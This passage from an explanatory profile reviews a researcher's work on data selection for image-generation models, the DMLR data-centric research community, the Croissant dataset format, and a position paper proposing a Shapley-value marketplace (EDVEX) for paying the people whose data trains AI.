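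Adding them made little difference to a simpler task, deciding whether an image contained cancer. On five of six test sets, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. It rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on the sixth, but those images came from only two patients. The researchers also found little sign that the model copied its training images. But they measured the output as a whole, so they cannot rule out that the model occasionally reproduces a patient's image.

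In 2025, Pais and colleagues studied whether data selection could make training such models more efficient. Besides the picture experiment, they trained models on a simpler task, generating points in the shape of a tree. Training took about 23 minutes without selection and 36 minutes with scoring throughout. Scoring only at the start added 38 seconds.

With the same number of training examples, scoring throughout reduced the average error from 0.156 to 0.102, but random selection reached 0.101 without any scoring. With the same training time, accuracy, a different measure, was 0.85 with scoring and 0.94 without selection, because the time spent scoring outweighed its benefit. The study's abstract also cites extra time as a reason to avoid early scoring, but that extra time was 38 seconds, only about 3% of the training time.

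The researchers stopped training in the picture experiment after 48 hours and 22,000 steps, although they had estimated that the model needed about 82,000. Selection might have a different effect on a fully trained model.

Later work supports their caution about complicated selection methods. *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026) calls random sampling a "notoriously strong baseline". Its own method, which favours complex images, helped with enlarging pictures and reading text in photographs, but did not significantly improve results on the other tasks.

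*Geometry-Aware Dataset Condensation for Diffusion Model Training* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports high-quality results from training on a small, carefully chosen part of ImageNet, a large photo collection, including at much higher resolution than the 2025 study used. However, it compares methods after the same number of training steps, so it does not show whether selection still saves time when the time spent choosing images is included.

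## What has he done about how data is documented, shared and paid for?

Oala helped organize a research community around datasets, and he is one of many contributors to Croissant, a common format for describing them. He also argues that the people who create training data should get a share of the revenue it generates. He and his co-authors support this with a list of public data deals, few of which mention sharing revenue with creators. They have proposed an exchange to fix this but have not tested it.

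### The case for public datasets

Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR) is a community, a workshop series and a journal. The first workshop under that name took place in Honolulu in July 2023, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Oala and 37 co-authors then wrote a report on the community's goals, with Oala as first author.

Oala and colleagues describe machine learning as a cycle in which researchers design an algorithm and feed it data, then go back to the data to work out how to design a better one. They suspect that going back to the data earns too little credit. Their example is MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. By October 2023, the papers by the US government researchers who gathered the handwriting had fewer than 150 citations in total, while a 1998 paper that researchers often cite as a stand-in for the dataset had 60,000.

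The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 1998 paper is also famous for its neural network. The report acknowledges that some data work, such as ImageNet, wins recognition.

The report also objects that the companies behind the leading models now usually keep their training data secret, although open datasets drove much of the progress of the 2010s. It calls for public datasets that people maintain like open-source software, with clear licences, detailed descriptions and regular corrections.

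The report also suggests data trusts, which manage access to data under agreed rules. For example, a hospital's patients could let a trust decide which researchers may use their scans. The report points to early versions in Delhi, Switzerland and the European Union, but it does not measure whether they produced more or better data.

Oala regularly helped organize the DMLR workshops but did not run DMLR as a whole. ICML's *DMLR Workshop* lists him among 16 organizers in 2023, and ICML's *Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR)* lists him among 19 in 2024. He was not an organizer of the 2024 workshop of the same name at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The DMLR journal published his report, but its web page does not list him among its six editors-in-chief.

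He also co-authored a poster at the 2023 workshop about identifying crop diseases in Ghana, which presented local data work as a precondition for data-centric research. Ruoxi Jia, Jiachen Wang and Feiyang Kang had posters there on estimating the value of data. All three later joined him in writing the paper on data deals.

### A common description for datasets

The workshop also included a talk on Croissant, a format for describing datasets. It comes from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes benchmarks and data standards. Datasets come in many layouts, so researchers often have to write new code to load each one. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and describes it in a form that software can read.

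The description has four layers. Suppose a laboratory publishes a zip archive of cell pictures and a spreadsheet of labels:

1. The metadata layer gives the collection's name, creators and licence.
2. The resource layer lists the files, in this case the archive and the spreadsheet.
3. The structure layer explains how the files fit together. Each record consists of one picture and the spreadsheet row with the same file name.
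4. The semantic layer explains what the parts mean for machine learning. One column contains the cell type that a model should predict, and another separates training pictures from test pictures.

A program can then load the pictures with the right labels, without anyone writing code for that particular dataset.

An extension for responsible AI adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data, its known biases and whether it contains personal information. Oala's audits of medical AI had found such details missing, including which cameras took the retinopathy pictures. A standard field would remind developers to record these details, but it cannot recover information that nobody kept or guarantee that an entry is true.

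The dataset platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML can generate Croissant files automatically. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required the files for new datasets submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track. Researchers therefore have to produce the files, but others may not use them. Filling in the responsible-AI fields still takes work, and a post about the track on the NeurIPS blog calls for platforms to export those fields and for more checks at submission.

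Oala's share of the work on Croissant is hard to judge because a 2024 version of the paper lists its 19 authors alphabetically.

He is also one of many co-authors of two MLCommons benchmarks for chatbots, the AI Safety Benchmark v0.5 (2024) and AILuminate (2025). Both test a chatbot with prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm and measure how often its answers are unsafe. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard and grades each system on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. Because they have so many authors, neither paper is evidence of Oala's personal views on AI risk.

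### Who gets paid for training data

Oala makes his most developed argument about the data economy in the paper he wrote with Jia and five others. It appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view and need not report an experiment.

Jia and colleagues distinguish data generators, whose work or activity creates data, from aggregators, such as publishers and online platforms, which collect the data and sell it to AI companies. They claim that data becomes more useful at each step while the generators lose their stake in it.

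The evidence is a list of 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of them. The public sources give no amount for 57 of the deals, and only six deals mention sharing revenue with generators. The disclosed amounts total $677.3 million, and the authors write that creators' royalties "round to almost zero" as a share of that total.

That last claim is weaker than it looks, because creators' royalties are undisclosed in five of the six revenue-sharing deals, which makes them unknown rather than zero. The sixth deal, with the publisher HarperCollins, pays $2,500 per book, and the total depends on how many books it covers.

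The $677.3 million is also rough. It counts one year of Google's $60 million annual payments to Reddit but all five years of OpenAI's $250 million deal with News Corp, which makes up 37% of the total. Four of the 73 entries are legal disputes, including *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI. The list is good evidence that the market is opaque and that few deals include a public promise to give creators a share, but it cannot show how much creators earn overall.

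### Three faults in the market

The paper blames three faults, the first of which is lost provenance. As people copy data, they lose the records of where it came from and what its creators agreed to. The paper cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information. Without such records, a company that wanted to pay the creators would not know whom to pay. Croissant helps because it has fields for the licence and the creators, but it does not track what happens to data inside a model.

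The second fault is unequal bargaining power. Reddit had data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, while the volunteers who wrote its posts received nothing. An individual user can accept the platform's terms or leave, but cannot negotiate with Google.

The third fault is poor price discovery. Most of the known deals pay a fixed sum, although neither side knows in advance how useful the data will be. If a news archive turns out to be valuable for a product nobody had thought of, the buyer usually keeps the gain. Creators who have been cut out also have no financial reason to correct errors or keep consent records up to date, which makes the first fault worse.

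### How the proposed exchange would work

Oala and his coauthors propose a remedy called the Equitable Data-Value Exchange (EDVEX), a marketplace design. Suppose a company wants to improve a model that recognizes skin diseases, and several small clinics have suitable pictures.

The exchange would first match the task with data. In a closed test environment, it would train small models on samples from different clinics and use the results to predict how much the full datasets would help the full model. It would then recommend the best combination of datasets, and the clinics that hold them would form a temporary union to sell their pictures together.

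Companies could bid for the bundle, or the price could depend on the predicted improvement. The clinics might also receive a percentage of later revenue. The exchange would record whose data went into which model so it could divide the money.

To divide it, the authors suggest the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with the average improvement it brings over every order in which the contributors could join. If $N$ is the set of $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ is the improvement from the data of a group $S$, contributor $i$ receives credit for

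$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose clinic A's pictures alone raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, clinic B's alone by 2, and both together by 5. If A joins first, it adds 4 points and B adds the remaining 1. If B joins first, it adds 2 and A adds 3. A's average contribution is 3.5 points and B's is 1.5, for a total of 5. If the company pays $10,000 for the bundle, A receives $7,000 and B $3,000.

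With two clinics there are only three combinations to test, but with 20 there are more than a million, and each would need its own trained model. At the 2024 DMLR workshop, Jia, Wang and Dawn Song, another of the paper's co-authors, presented a faster approximation that estimates Shapley values during a single training run.

The test environment would also have to solve an older problem. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) points out that buyers cannot judge data without examining it, and can copy it once they have. A closed environment could let a company see the predicted improvement without seeing the pictures. Jia and colleagues leave open how much a seller must reveal, and whether small tests give reliable predictions for every kind of data and model.

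### Would it work?

If thousands of people can supply the same data, a buyer can choose the cheapest. A dataset's Shapley value also falls when someone else supplies the same data. If a third clinic joins with pictures identical to B's, the total improvement stays at 5 points, but B's credit drops from 1.5 to about 0.83.

The third clinic also gets 0.83, so the two copies together earn about 1.67, more than B earned alone. B could therefore raise its income by registering the same pictures twice under different names. The exchange would need a way to detect duplicates. The paper lists the general problem of sellers gaming the measure as unsolved.

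The authors hope that unions of contributors could resist falling prices, and that some data that looks redundant will prove valuable when combined with other data. They concede that prices for truly interchangeable data may still collapse. Much of what ordinary people produce online may be of this kind. A clinic with pictures of a rare disease has a better chance of being paid than someone who posts restaurant reviews.

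**Synthetic data.** AI companies could also avoid paying people by training on data that models generate. The authors reply that models trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate, and that medicine and robotics still need real-world measurements. Oala's tissue-image experiment fits this view, since the artificial images worked best as a supplement to real ones. This suggests that some real data will keep its value, but it doesn't show that most people who generate data will have something to sell.

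Reddit's users get a free forum in return for their posts. The paper accepts this kind of exchange but says people should know what their data is worth, especially when a platform sells it for a purpose unrelated to the service. That is a reasonable answer for posts written before anyone expected AI companies to buy them, but it is less persuasive for people who know about the sales and keep posting.

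The same example raises doubt about the paper's larger warning that the supply of good data will shrink if the people who generate it remain unpaid, since Reddit's volunteers wrote an enormous amount for free. The warning remains a hypothesis because a list of deals shows who has a contract, but not whether unpaid people stop creating data.

The authors also acknowledge that their list leaves out private deals and leans towards large, English-language and American ones, and that they have not built the exchange or run a pilot.

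### Other counts and other remedies

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, of Open Data Labs, reach a similar conclusion from a different list. They write that 7 of 24 major deals (29%) compensate the original creators, though their own table has eight deals marked "yes", nine marked "no" and seven unclear or in some other category. The share in Jia and colleagues' list is 8%.

The two percentages are not directly comparable because Oderinwale and Kazlauskas include direct payments as well as revenue shares. Their list contains purchases from video creators, a $1.5 billion legal settlement with authors, and Mercor, a company that pays experts to produce new training data and had annual revenue of about $450 million. People with scarce knowledge can evidently already earn money from AI training without an exchange like EDVEX.

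Their list also includes the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which gives its journalists 25% of its revenue from AI licensing. Jia and colleagues list the newspaper's deal with OpenAI without a revenue share. The journalists won their share through their union, and nobody had to calculate what each article contributed to a model. This supports the proposal in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) that journalists, researchers and other producers appoint representatives to negotiate for them. EDVEX also relies on collective selling, but it needs much more new technology.

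The market has started to change since the period covered by the paper's list. According to Quartz (2026), publishers now receive payments when AI systems fetch their content, and Reddit is discussing prices that would rise with the value of its data. This addresses fixed prices, but the money still goes to publishers and platforms. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) reports a more direct approach, a marketplace launched in August where consumers sell their own data to companies.

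Paying for data is also in some tension with Oala's earlier call for public datasets. An article in ProMarket warns that licensing replaces the open web with a restricted data economy, in which whoever controls large archives gains power over AI development. A university laboratory that could once download a dataset for free might be unable to afford it. Oala has not reversed his position, since the DMLR report had already mentioned data trusts and shared ownership, but a market would not by itself produce the public datasets he asked for in 2023.

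### What Brickroad stands to gain

Brickroad, which Oala co-founded, would probably benefit from such a market. *Alternative or Emo Data?*, in the industry newsletter It's Pronounced Data, describes its business as automating how AI labs find, evaluate and buy data. The newsletter's writer calls Brickroad's team "good friends". The company was then raising $2 million from investors. The Alternative Data Podcast's *The Brickroad Episode* (2026) calls it a data sourcing company that started by serving AI labs.

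This is close to what EDVEX would do, and the paper lists new business for platform companies as one of the benefits. Brickroad's website hosts an interactive version of the deal list, and Oala thanks Brickroad co-founder Freeman Lewin for discussions about the manuscript.

The list cites public sources, so readers can check it whatever its authors' interests. Oala's stake is a better reason for caution about the proposed remedy than about the list. The paper covers alternatives such as regulation and data cooperatives only briefly before favouring a marketplace. The newsletter promotes Brickroad as a way for buyers to get data faster and does not mention paying the people who created that data.
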